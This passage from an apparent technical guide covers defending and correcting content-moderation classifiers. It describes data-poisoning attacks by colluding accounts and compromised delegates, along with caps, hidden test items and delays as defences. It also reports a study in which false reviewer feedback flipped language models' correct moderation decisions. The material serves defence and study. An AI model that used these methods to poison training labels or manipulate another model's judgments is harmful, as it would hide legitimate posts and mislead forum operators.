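This reply works only if the attacker is limited in some way. Christiano suggested assuming that at least 10% of users are honest, or that at least 10% of honest users' friends on some outside social network are honest. Each honest user might then have to deal with about ten bad contributions, which is manageable. To keep the share of honest users high enough, a forum could rely on existing friendships and let strangers join by paying a small fee or proving their identity.

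Dai objected that the analysis overlooked an attacker who wants the power to hide particular comments while the forum otherwise works normally. The objection seems right, and a guarantee about average error does not answer it. Suppose attackers on the hypothetical forum hide 50 acceptable posts by one critic in a month. The classifier's accuracy over a million posts falls only from 99.305% to 99.300%, so the regret bound could still hold while the critic's posts are hidden.

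The assumption about honest users has a similar gap. Whether 10 or 90 per cent of all members are honest, an attacker could control nearly everyone who votes on an obscure topic.

In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano said that the real fix was Buterin's refundable deposit on each comment, because each bad comment posted to train the model then costs the attacker money. But the fake accounts can also train the model by voting on bad comments that other people wrote. A deposit on comments does not cover that, so they would have to pay to vote as well. Another participant, Lumifer, predicted that a forum requiring deposits would get very few contributions.

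Christiano did not claim his scheme was secure, but he thought a forum with little at stake could simply try it. ChristianKl, who had moderated forums, thought most attackers were too unsophisticated for any of this to matter much. Christiano shared that intuition in 2016 but expected AI to make clever manipulation cheaper. A language model can now write thousands of bland, plausible comments for very little money, so an operator should not count on attackers being clumsy.

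### False feedback to language models

Some operators have a language model first judge a post, then show it a reviewer's response and ask it to decide again. Honest feedback can correct the model's mistakes, but a dishonest reviewer can cause it to reverse a correct decision. The feedback can affect the decision on that post immediately because the model doesn't need to be retrained.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind CaseLaw, measured the problem on two English datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains 44,671 social media posts about stereotypes and bias, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains 19,133 posts, many of which express hatred indirectly. The main experiments used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. The table shows their accuracy before any feedback and after the most damaging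 of four kinds of false feedback.

| Model | Social Bias: before | Social Bias: after | Implicit Hate: before | Implicit Hate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 63% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 44% | 76% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% | 65% | 30% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 45% | 72% | 43% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored almost the same on the Social Bias posts at the start but ended 20 points apart. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference to an operator. Claude 4.5, which the researchers tested separately, fell from 86% to 38% on the same posts.

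These figures come from a very hostile setting, in which every reviewer argues for the wrong answer, and the models are not the newest. But more capable models may not resist false feedback better. Across three sizes of Qwen3.5, accuracy on the Social Bias posts rose with model size before false feedback, from 65% to 79%, but fell with size after it, from 43% to 20%. The smallest model lost less accuracy mainly because it tended to call everything hateful.

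On the Implicit Hate posts, it was much easier to make the four main models label acceptable posts hateful than to make them label hateful posts acceptable. The feedback that did the most damage overall reduced their accuracy on acceptable posts by an average of 70% from its starting level, but on hateful posts by only 23%. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite weakness, judging fewer than 3% of hateful posts correctly after the more elaborate kinds of feedback, so an operator has to test its own model for both kinds of error.

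Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B honest feedback, which argued for the right answer. Honest feedback raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points and false feedback lowered it by 26.5, averaged over both datasets and all four kinds of feedback.

The models started with an average accuracy of about 73%, so honest feedback could add at most 27 points, and it added over half of that. False feedback could remove up to 73 points and removed a little over a third. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that false feedback was more persuasive. On these averages, reviewer feedback does more harm than good once about 36% of it supports the wrong answer, assuming that honest and false reviewers see a similar mix of posts.

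A sincere reviewer who misreads a post also argues for the wrong answer. If outsiders misread 40% of posts in the forum's dialect and give a model like these their opinions, its decisions on dialect posts could get worse without anyone intending harm.

The defences helped only in part. Showing the model a supporting reviewer alongside the hostile one brought Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Social Bias posts back up from 22% to 54%, but the model now called almost everything hateful, so it judged nearly every hateful post correctly and only 8% of the acceptable ones. Telling the model to judge afresh without relying on the feedback brought Qwen3-8B back up to 44%, with most of the gain on acceptable posts, but raised Gemma4-E4B only from 47% to 50%. A neutral request to look again did not restore accuracy either, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further after it.

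Fine-tuning worked much better. After the researchers trained three open models on examples of such exchanges, false feedback reduced accuracy by only one to four per cent relative to accuracy without it. The remaining losses were mostly on acceptable posts. Before using a model trained this way, an operator should check that it still changes its answer when a reviewer is right, because a model that ignored all feedback would pass any test of resistance but be impossible to correct.

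The same danger grows wherever a system stores corrections and reuses them, since one false correction can then affect many later decisions.

### Limiting each account's share

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one account can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples from each user, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user.

Suppose 2,000 honest members of the forum each relabel three posts in a month, and 100 colluding accounts each relabel 50. The colluding accounts supply 5,000 of the 11,000 labels, or 45%. If the forum accepts only three labels per account, the colluding accounts supply 300 of 6,300, or under 5%. It would take nearly 1,700 colluding accounts to get back to 45%.

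| Rule | Colluding labels | Honest labels | Colluding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5,000 | 6,000 | 45% |
| Each account's nth label counts as 1/n | 450 | 3,667 | 11% |
| Three labels per account | 300 | 6,000 | 5% |
| Three labels per account, one narrow topic | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The last row shows why a cap isn't enough. Honest members spread their labels over everything they read, so only 100 of their 6,000 may concern a particular topic, such as a dispute between two local clubs. The colluding accounts can put all 300 of their labels there and outnumber the honest ones three to one. An operator who didn't break the labels down by topic would see only the colluding accounts' overall share of 5%, which looks safe.

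Assigning posts to labellers at random would help, because the colluding accounts could no longer choose which posts to label. If the forum assigns the same 6,300 labelling tasks this way, and 400 of them concern the clubs, the colluding accounts will get about 19 of those 400, which returns their share of the topic's labels to about 5%. A further cap on the total number of labels per topic would not help, since it would also hold back honest labels.

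Volunteers are useful partly because they notice errors that nobody sent them to look for, and random assignment alone loses that benefit. The forum can keep it by letting members nominate any post for review but taking training labels only from reviewers it has assigned. A member who sees a misjudged post in the dialect can still bring it up, and if a group nominates 300 posts about the clubs, other people will label them.

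A commenter on Dai's post, gilch, suggested a similar scheme as a game. Before posting, a member would judge two recent posts and predict how an unknown partner would judge them. The judgment would apply only if both agreed. With 100 colluding accounts among 2,100, each colluder would have less than a 5% chance of being paired with another. But the game rewards members for predicting the common opinion, so someone who reads a dialect post correctly would lose points when a partner misread it.

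Bursztein writes that widespread caps on what one account or internet address can do are a major reason why criminals buy and sell both in bulk. A cap works best if creating an account takes money, time or proof of identity. Each of these requirements also keeps out some honest people, and proving identity is a serious risk for anyone who reports extremists.

An operator can't apply a cap of three to its delegates either, because that would defeat the purpose of letting a dialect speaker label 200 posts a week. For people who contribute a lot, the operator has to control how good the labels are instead of limiting their number.

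### Reputation and hidden test items

A reputation system gives more weight to accounts whose past labels turned out to be right, which makes a new fake account less useful. But an attacker can create accounts months ahead and easily build a good record by labelling obvious advertisements correctly. If each account has a single reputation for all posts, the attacker can then use that record to win an argument about the clubs.

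An account's reputation should be specific to a kind of content and fade with time. Labelling 100 advertisements correctly shows only that an account can recognise advertisements. Someone also has to decide which past labels were right, and judging them by agreement with the majority favours people who share the majority's blind spots.

The operator can get a more independent measure from hidden test items, posts with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Suppose an honest reviewer labels 95% of posts correctly and a saboteur labels 80% correctly. Ten test items aren't enough to distinguish them, because the honest reviewer has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. With 50, the honest reviewer will miss two or three on average and the saboteur about ten, so the operator can usually tell them apart.

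A more careful saboteur is harder to catch. Someone who mislabels only posts about the clubs, which make up 1% of all posts, scores higher than an honest reviewer on most tests. Fifty random test items have only a 40% chance of including one of those posts. The operator would have to guess which topics someone might want to manipulate and write tests for them.

Colluding accounts can also identify a test item by discovering that many of them have received it. The forum therefore needs to keep adding new test items that look like ordinary posts, and preparing them takes time from the people best qualified to judge difficult cases. A small forum could reuse posts from its random audits, since a person has already reviewed them and outsiders don't know which posts were audited.

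### Looking for coordination

Operators can also look for accounts that behave alike. A hundred accounts that label the same 50 posts in the same direction within an hour are probably not acting independently. The narrow attack on the clubs would be obvious in a chart of labels by topic and week.

An honest minority can look much like a coordinated attack. Suppose 30 dialect speakers hear that the forum's classifier keeps misclassifying their posts, and they spend an evening correcting it. They label the same posts, agree with one another, and contradict both the classifier and most other reviewers. A program that removed suspicious groups would probably remove them, and the operator would wrongly believe the program had stopped an attack.

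The SpamBayes defence, which tests how each new message affects the filter, has a similar flaw. If the forum's known labels came from people who misread the dialect, correct labels on dialect posts would appear to cause errors, and the defence would reject them.

Unusual behaviour justifies reading some of the labels, but not deleting them automatically. If someone who understands the dialect checks 40 of the group's labels and finds 38 correct, the forum has learned about a blind spot. If 30 are wrong, it should set the rest aside and check the accounts.

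### Delay and human review

Holding new labels for two weeks before training gives the operator time to notice a surge. It also makes attacks harder to refine, because an attacker who has to wait weeks to see whether a batch of false labels worked can try far fewer variations. Bursztein recommends giving people who probe a classifier for weaknesses as little feedback as possible and delaying it as long as possible.

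Delay also lets the operator keep the new labels apart from the old ones. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes two cases for a spam filter. If the defender has a clean model from before the attack, only the new batch is suspect. Separating out the attack messages is harder if they were already in the data when the defender built its first model. The forum should therefore keep a copy of its data and model from before it let outsiders relabel. That copy will contain the old blind spots, so if the new labels conflict with it, that is again a reason to check them, but not proof that they are false.

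Waiting also delays honest corrections. The forum can reduce this delay by restoring a wrongly removed post as soon as a moderator has checked it, and holding back only its use in training. A post that contains a credible threat also needs review the same day, whatever happens to its label afterwards.

Reports should not trigger a penalty by themselves. Bursztein advises operators to check whether feedback is genuine and combine it with other evidence before acting on it. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from manipulation. Attackers sometimes buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo, either to hide their own activity or to get that person penalised.

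Reports can cause harm even when a person reviews them before the system acts. If 100 accounts each report 50 acceptable posts, a moderator who spends six seconds on each report loses more than eight hours. The forum can group reports of the same post into one case, which helps when the accounts all report the same 50 posts but not when they report 5,000 different ones. It can also leave a reported post visible until someone has looked at it, unless the suspected harm is severe. Hackaday had trouble because its system acted on comments before a person had judged the reports.

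### When the trusted delegate is the problem

These defences assume that the operator can rely on someone to check everyone else. A delegate has more influence than a fake account and attracts less suspicion. A dialect speaker who labels 200 posts a week for six months supplies 5,200 labels, perhaps nearly all the training data for that dialect.

Suppose this delegate labels 190 of the 200 posts correctly each week but wrongly marks the other ten, all by members of a rival political group, as violations. A second person who rechecks a random 20 labels has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors. But an honest reviewer who is right 95% of the time would also average one error in 20, so the forum would probably not act on the result.

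The operator can detect the pattern by checking which posts are mislabelled and in which direction. For example, the delegate might label 20 posts by the rival group each week and get half of them wrong, always in the same direction. The second person should recheck those 20 posts instead of a random 20.

A second labeller has to understand the dialect and shouldn't share the delegate's loyalties. The forum could give two delegates with different sympathies some of the same posts and hide each one's labels from the other. A few dozen shared posts a week would be enough to reveal a large difference in how they label political content. If nobody else at the forum can read the dialect, the operator can bring in an outside speaker for a day every few months, which is much better than no check.

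Some of these disagreements will be sincere. A partisan delegate may honestly believe that the other side's insults break the rule and that their own side's are fair comment. The operator doesn't need to prove bad faith before sending such cases to a panel. Moderators who saw the Venire system told Koshy and colleagues that its panel recommendations could reveal disagreements the team was missing and keep new moderators from making controversial rulings alone. Panels would also help with a partisan delegate, unless the rest of the team shares the bias.

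An account can be compromised even if the delegate is honest, because someone else may be using their password. The signs are sudden changes, such as a delegate who normally labels 40 posts on weekday evenings labelling 200 early in the morning, or one who starts marking most posts acceptable after months of marking most as violations. The forum should pause the account's labels and contact the delegate some other way, since a message sent through the account would reach the intruder. It should then recheck every label made since the delegate was last known to control the account.

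Limits set in advance help more here than a clever detector. If labels are capped at 200 a week and held for two weeks, an intruder who goes unnoticed for ten days can add at most a few hundred labels, and none of them will have reached the classifier.

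## Applying corrections to the classifier

Once the forum has a batch of corrected labels it trusts, the operator should sort the errors by cause before changing anything. Retraining the classifier on those labels is often the wrong fix, because the errors may come from a word list, a threshold or the rule itself.

### Sorting errors by cause

Patrollers on Italian Wikipedia grouped the false positives from their damage model, which came from the Wikimedia Foundation's scoring service, ORES, by theme. One theme was "correzioni verbo avere", or corrections to the verb "to have". Halfaker and Geiger write that the patrollers came up with the grouping themselves, and that each theme pointed to a possible bug in the model.

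That heading led the engineers to a list of informal words that all their patrolling models used as an input. The list included "ha" as a sign of laughter because most Wikipedias in other languages get some vandalism in English. But "ha" also means "has" in Italian, so the model classified some Italian editors' verb corrections as vandalism. The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list, and the new model could still treat "hahaha" as laughter.

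A single report might have had many explanations, such as a very short edit or a new editor, but several reports about the verb "ha" suggested that the model was receiving it as an informal word. The engineers could have relabelled the edits and retrained the model, but that would not have changed that input. The model could then have reduced the errors only by giving less weight to informal words in general, which would probably have let more vandalism through.

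Similar complaints can have different causes. Editors also reported that ORES was biased against people without accounts. To test this, the engineers changed only the information about who had made each edit and rescored it. For one edit, marking the editor as unregistered raised the estimated probability of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%. When they marked every editor in the test set as unregistered, the linear model then in use flagged nearly all the edits. A model built from many decision trees could still distinguish good edits from bad, so the engineers fixed the problem by switching to that type of model.

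On Spanish Wikipedia, confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES rated their edits poorly. PatruBOT, a volunteer's program, was undoing edits automatically and using too low a threshold. Editors audited its decisions, an administrator blocked it, and a later bot took over with a higher threshold, so nobody had to change the model.

### A correction that lowered the test score

The same team worked with a volunteer from Basque Wikipedia on a model that rated article quality. Basque editors had drafted a quality scale but had not yet applied it, so the team prepared a sample of articles for them to label. After a year of use, the volunteer noticed that the model gave too much weight to category links, which file an article under subjects such as "Rivers of Spain". The engineers removed those features and retrained the model. Its measured fit fell slightly, but editors said its ratings now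 better matched their own idea of quality.

Both results can be right. Category links probably did help predict the labels, because editors who take care over an article also tend to categorise it. But adding links to a poor article doesn't make it a good one. The only evidence for the improvement is the editors' impression, and they may have liked the new model partly because one of them had asked for it. An operator could check for this bias by showing editors pairs of ratings without revealing which model produced each.

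A small fall in the test score is a weak reason to reject a correction, especially if the people who labelled the test items made the same mistake that engineers are trying to fix.

### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia has since moved its models to a newer service called Lift Wing. According to *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a page in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, the old ORES models also run there, but the team offers new "Revert Risk" models in place of the damage and good-faith ones.

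*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the risk that someone will undo an edit. The model covers 47 languages and replaces fixed word lists, which ignore context, with a language model that processes the changed text. That should make the "ha" mistake less likely, because the input includes the Italian sentence around the word. If the model still makes such a mistake, engineers have to correct it through training, because there is no list to delete the word from.

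The training labels have also changed. This model learned from whether editors undid past edits, so if patrollers habitually undo good edits by newcomers, it can learn to flag similar edits. Its developers report that it outperforms ORES, although a test based on undone edits may favour a model trained to predict them.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) included a check on that problem in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, a study of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. An experienced editor labelled 1,000 edits and gave a definite answer for 755. The new model also beat ORES, the system Wikidata was still using, on those edits. The proposed successor to ORES needed testing with editors before it could be deployed.

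### One wrongly flagged post

Suppose a forum member who organises motorcycle rides for lesbians posts "Us dykes are riding to the coast on Sunday". "Dyke" is a slur when outsiders use it as an insult, but many lesbians have reclaimed it as a proud name for themselves. The classifier gives the post a score of 0.82, which is above the forum's threshold of 0.5, so the forum flags it. A delegate then relabels the post as acceptable.

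An engineer can diagnose this error much as the ORES team did, by replacing "dykes" with "lesbians" and scoring the post again. If the score drops to 0.04, the word caused the flag. If it barely moves, something else did, and changing how the classifier treats the word will not help.

Suppose 1,000 posts a month use the word. The use is acceptable in 600 of them, but the classifier flags 500 of those. The other 400 are abusive, and it flags 380.

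The smallest correction is to make an exception for a single post. This takes effect immediately but changes no other decision, so the classifier will probably flag the organiser's next announcement too. The exception should not extend to other posts with the same wording. If the forum always allowed "Happy birthday, you old dyke", it would allow strangers to use the phrase as a taunt as well as friends to use it as a joke.

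### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold to 0.85 would also release the post. But some posts on every other subject also score between 0.5 and 0.85, and many of those are abusive. The table shows what might happen on the forum in a month.

| Change | Acceptable posts with the word, flagged | All acceptable posts flagged | All violating posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4,950 | 2,000 |
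| Threshold of 0.85 for every post | 200 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Threshold of 0.85 only for posts with the word | 200 | 4,650 | 2,050 |

Raising the threshold for every post lowers recall from 80% to 55%, which more than doubles the missed violations. That could be reasonable if the forum removes too much of everything, as PatruBOT did, but it adds many missed violations just to correct how the classifier treats one word. Raising the threshold only for posts with that word spares the same 300 of them from removal and adds only 50 missed violations.

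Even the narrower change leaves 200 acceptable posts flagged. They score above 0.85, and so do 330 of the abusive ones. Moving a threshold changes how many posts the system acts on but not their ranking, so it can't separate acceptable posts from abusive ones that the classifier scores alike. The same is true of a language model that takes the policy as input, if the operator has it produce a probability and applies a threshold, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* describes.

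### Changing an input

If the classifier uses a list of slurs, the engineer could remove "dyke" from it, as the ORES team did with "ha". Wrong flags on posts containing the word might fall from 500 to 50. But the classifier might then catch only 150 of the 400 abusive posts, down from 380, because it would miss those with no other signs of hostility.

Deleting "ha" worked because the word is an ordinary verb in Italian and is almost no evidence of vandalism. "Dyke" is still some evidence of abuse, so the classifier needs more information about how the writer is using it. The engineer could add an input for whether the post is in a group whose moderators allow the word. Recording which members are lesbian would be more direct, but it would be intrusive, and dangerous for them if the data leaked.

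### Correcting too little or too much

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Suppose the engineer fine-tunes the classifier on the organiser's post and a dozen similar announcements, all relabelled as acceptable. Training adjusts the model until it gives those posts low scores. The model may do this by memorising the posts, or by learning to treat some feature they share as a sign that a post is acceptable. The labels alone don't indicate which feature matters.

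The table shows how three models, each of which learned something different from the same corrections, might classify four posts.

| Post | Correct label | Model memorised the announcements | Model learned that the word is harmless | Model learned that riding is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected announcement | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Proud dyke, ten years out today" | Acceptable | Violating | Acceptable | Violating |
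| "Get off this forum, you dyke" | Violating | Violating | Acceptable | Violating |
| "Someone should cut that rider's brakes" | Violating | Violating | Violating | Acceptable |

The first model has generalised too little, and the other two in the wrong direction. Retesting the corrected post would not reveal these problems, because all three models classify it properly.

More training on the same dozen posts doesn't solve this. A light update may have no effect beyond those posts, while a heavy one can lower the scores of anything that resembles them. The training set needs different examples, including some that contradict the wrong generalizations.

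### Old data, weights and contrasting pairs

A batch labelled entirely "acceptable" can also train a classifier to give lower scores in general. The Pinterest experiment in which engineers retrained mainly on known errors showed how badly such an update can go. Mixing in old labelled posts, a technique called replay, penalises the model when it starts to misclassify posts it previously got right.

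Suppose the delegate labels 300 posts with the word, 180 acceptable and 120 abusive. The engineer mixes them with 5,700 posts from the original training set, so the new labels make up 5% of the examples. If that is too little to change the model's behaviour, the engineer can give each new label more weight in the training penalty. A weight of 5 raises their share of the total weight to 21%, and a weight of 20 raises it to 51%. At a weight of 20, the 300 posts containing one word affect training more than the 5,700 original posts, and each mistake in the new labels counts twenty times.

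Replay can also bring back the original error. A random training set of 20,000 posts would contain about 20 with the word. If earlier labellers marked them all as violating, those labels contradict the new ones. The delegate should recheck those posts before the engineer reuses them.

Contrasting pairs correct wrong lessons more directly. Each pair contains two posts that are as similar as possible but have opposite labels. "Us dykes are riding on Sunday" is acceptable, and "No dykes on our ride on Sunday" is not. Both contain the slur, the ride and the day, so the model cannot use any of those to tell them apart. The pairs also need to vary. If "us" appears in every acceptable example, the model may learn to accept "Us normal people don't want dykes here".

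With 300 well-chosen labels, a good update might reduce wrong flags on posts with the word from 500 to 100, while the classifier catches 360 of the abusive posts instead of 380. Over all traffic, wrong flags would fall to 4,550 and missed violations would rise only to 2,020. These figures are invented, but they show why a targeted correction need not involve the large trade-off of a higher threshold. Whether a real update achieves this depends on its side effects, which researchers have measured in several systems.

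Relabelling can't resolve some cases. "Happy birthday, you old dyke" may be affectionate from a friend and abusive from a stranger. If 70% of such posts are friendly and the classifier's only input is the text, training pushes its abuse score towards 0.3, and the forum lets all of them through. To tell them apart, the classifier would need other input, such as whether the two people have often talked before.

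### Retraining from the beginning

The engineer can also discard the model and train a new one on the whole corrected dataset. This removes the influence of labels the forum has deleted or replaced, whereas fine-tuning may only hide it. Correcting the old labels alone would do little to improve how the classifier handles the slur, because only about 12 of the 20,000 would change. The engineer would still need the delegate's 300 new labels.

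Full retraining also changes decisions unrelated to the correction. Gomez and colleagues found that toxicity models can disagree about individual texts just because they started from different random seeds. Some members would therefore see posts flagged that the old model would have passed, and the engineer could not trace the change to any label.

Retraining can also be slow. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* estimates that retraining a system for text and images after a policy change typically takes weeks, including collecting and labelling data. It proposes splitting the system into a model that describes each item in words and a second model that judges the description, so that engineers can retrain only the second. For the forum, this would work only if the description showed who was speaking. If it read "a post that uses a slur for lesbians" and left out the "us", the second model could not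 apply the correction.

### Rewriting the policy

With a policy-following model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can correct an error by changing the written rule. OpenAI says it can update policies for its internal version faster than it could retrain a classifier.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rule, and four to six short examples. The examples should be close to the boundary and include both kinds of post, so contrasting pairs are useful here as well. The guide also advises against words such as "usually", and suggests stating which rule wins in a conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person. The forum might write:

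- **Allowed:** an author uses a slur for themselves or for a group they say they belong to.
- **Violating:** an author uses a slur to insult someone, even if the author belongs to the group. This rule takes priority.
- **Send to a moderator:** the post does not show who the author means or how they mean it.

This change is much broader than the delegate's correction because it applies immediately to every slur and every group, including slurs that few of their targets have reclaimed. An abusive author can also claim to belong to the group. The forum could limit the exception to named words until it has asked other groups what they want. The guide recommends testing a revised policy on content before rollout to see how the labels would change, which would expose some of these problems.

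Exceptions also accumulate. The guide says that early testing suggests a best length of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, and that putting more policies in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified only 46.3% of items correctly under several policies at once. The test is strict because one wrong answer under any policy counts as failure, but it is close to what a forum with many rules needs.

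Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare label definitions roughly halved the share of Bluesky posts that models flagged and raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. The complete policy was about 3,000 words long. They did not report results for gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator that uses it should try both a short and a long version of its policy.

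A rule in the prompt may also have no effect. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts Bluesky had moderated, each model never cited about half of the 177 rules. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the second tended to cite the exceptions. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the pattern suggests the forum's new exception could work well with one model and fail with another.

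Specialised safety models were harder to steer than general ones. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24 on random posts even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Shieldstral, released in 2026 and built to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, though fewer than 3% were unsafe. An operator therefore can't assume that a model designed to accept a policy will follow it. *CoPE* (2025) presents another small model of this kind, meant to follow complex policies and run fast enough for high-volume moderation.

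### Adding precedents

The forum could instead store the corrected post as a precedent. In the system that Lu and colleagues built for Xiaohongshu, each of the 16 most similar stored cases votes only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. This threshold controls how widely a correction applies. If the organiser's post has a threshold of 0.95, it affects only near-copies. At 0.80, it might also vote to accept abusive posts about lesbians and motorcycles.

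Lu and colleagues choose each threshold by testing how it affects missed violations and wrong flags on other labelled posts. Even with a good threshold, one acceptable precedent may lose the vote to five older ones marked as violating. Adding twenty near-copies of the acceptable precedent would win the vote but could also let through real abuse with similar wording. Lu and colleagues warn that nearly identical cases can multiply a labelling error and recommend keeping the stored cases distinct.

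The system was tested on a policy change that introduced exceptions, so the test is a useful comparison for the reclaimed slur. The figures are averages over four levels of risk.

| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored precedents with votes | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
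| Fine-tuned model with retrieved examples | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |

The precedent system adapted much better, but the benchmark is the company's own, and any model trained only on the old labels would be expected to do badly under new ones. Avoiding retraining saves computing time, but people still have to decide what the new labels should be. The policy change altered a fifth of all labels, which would be about 8,000 in a library of 40,000 cases.

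Operators can also put past decisions into a language model's prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. For the best models, typical examples of each label worked about as well as the written policy, but using the moderated posts most similar to the one under review made models flag too many posts, often as "rude". One likely reason is that the safe examples were not chosen for similarity, so the prompt contained many harmful posts like the new one and few harmless ones. For the slur, the forum should include acceptable posts that use it in the prompt. Prompts with examples were also slow. One open model processed about 10 posts a minute with them, compared with 49 with only the full policy.

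### Removing temporary repairs

The forum can make quick repairs while it prepares a slower one. It could restore the organiser's post within minutes, raise the threshold that afternoon for posts containing the word, and train the classifier on the delegate's 300 labels in the next scheduled update.

Engineers must then remove the special threshold. The retrained classifier gives acceptable uses of the word lower scores, so few still need the extra protection, and a threshold of 0.85 would mostly let through abusive posts that the new model had scored correctly. Engineers should record the reason for each temporary repair and test the new model with the repair switched off.

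## What studies found when classifiers were corrected

An update can raise a classifier's accuracy and still break decisions that used to be right. A negative flip is an item that the old model judged correctly and the updated model judges wrongly. A positive flip is an old error that the update fixes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all tested items that go from right to wrong:

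NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(old prediction = correct label and new prediction ≠ correct label)

N is the number of items, and 1(…) equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can rise only slightly even when many predictions change in both directions. The table shows an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on 10,000 posts.

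| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update corrected 300 misclassified posts but misclassified 200 that had been classified correctly, so its negative flip rate is 2%. The same net gain of 100 posts could have come from 100 fixes and no new errors, or from 500 fixes and 400 new errors.

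A rate over all traffic can also make serious damage look small. The crude update that exempted posts in quotation marks removed 1,000 of the forum's wrong flags and added 1,000 missed violations, which left accuracy unchanged. If it changed nothing else, its negative flip rate was only 0.1%, yet the forum now missed one in eight of the violations it had caught before. Operators need separate flip rates for violating and acceptable posts.

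### Flips between image classifiers

Most research that counts negative flips uses photographs. Yan and colleagues found that flips occur even when nobody corrects anything. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values each classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test photos correctly, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly between fixes and new errors, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the photos without improving accuracy. Gomez and colleagues' toxicity models were unstable in the same way, so the effect is not limited to photographs.

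Negative flips still occur with fine-tuning. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, two models fine-tuned from the same starting model had a negative flip rate of 7.8%.

More training data improved accuracy but did not stop the new model from getting some photos wrong that the old one had classified correctly. The error rate fell from 28.6% for the old model, trained on half the photos in each category, to 23.7% for the new one, trained on all of them. The new model fixed the old model's errors on about 8.9% of the test photos but made new errors on 4.0%, or nearly one new error for every two fixes.

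Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, a training method that reduces these flips by adding a penalty when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's. The penalty has a weight of 1 on every training item and an extra weight of 5 on items the old model got right, so the new model is penalised less for departing from the old model's mistakes. They compared focal distillation with other approaches by training the same small network twice on ImageNet.

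| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on labels the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Old and new models each replaced by 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

The sixteen-network version had the fewest flips, but running sixteen networks for every decision would be too expensive for most operators. Focal distillation avoids that cost. In the test with more training data, it cut the negative flip rate from 4.0% to 2.9%, but it also cut the share of photos that the new model fixed from about 8.9% to 6.5%, so the error rate was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

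The method has a further weakness for delegated relabelling because it depends on the training labels to identify what the old model got right. If earlier labellers misread the regional dialect and the old model learned their misreading, the method would treat those mistakes as correct and protect them. The engineer should recheck the labels in the affected slice first, or leave that slice out of the penalty.

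Yan and colleagues found that flipped photos tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but many other photos did too, so the measure could not clearly separate them. Reviewing only uncertain items is therefore an imprecise way to find flips.

### Adding new categories

Flips become more common when an update adds categories, such as when a platform trains its classifier to recognise a new kind of violation. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained an old model on half the categories in an image collection and a new model on all of them, then tested both on pictures from the original half. With ordinary training, the negative flip rate was 14.0% on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and 9.2% on ImageNet.

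Ricci and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and remove it afterwards. The bonus makes the new categories easier to predict, so the model has to learn stronger evidence for the old ones. The bonus alone would weaken performance on the new categories, so the method also trains the model to match correct answers from two other models, the old one and one newly trained on everything.

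One version of the method lowered the negative flip rate to 9.3% on CIFAR100 and 6.1% on ImageNet, and had slightly lower overall error rates than ordinary training. A comparable version of focal distillation reached 11.9% and 8.1%. Even so, about one in eleven of the CIFAR100 pictures from the original categories still went from right to wrong. The forum's classifier has only two possible answers, so it could not use the bonus unless the operator split violations into types and later added a new type.

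### Flips over repeated rounds of labelling

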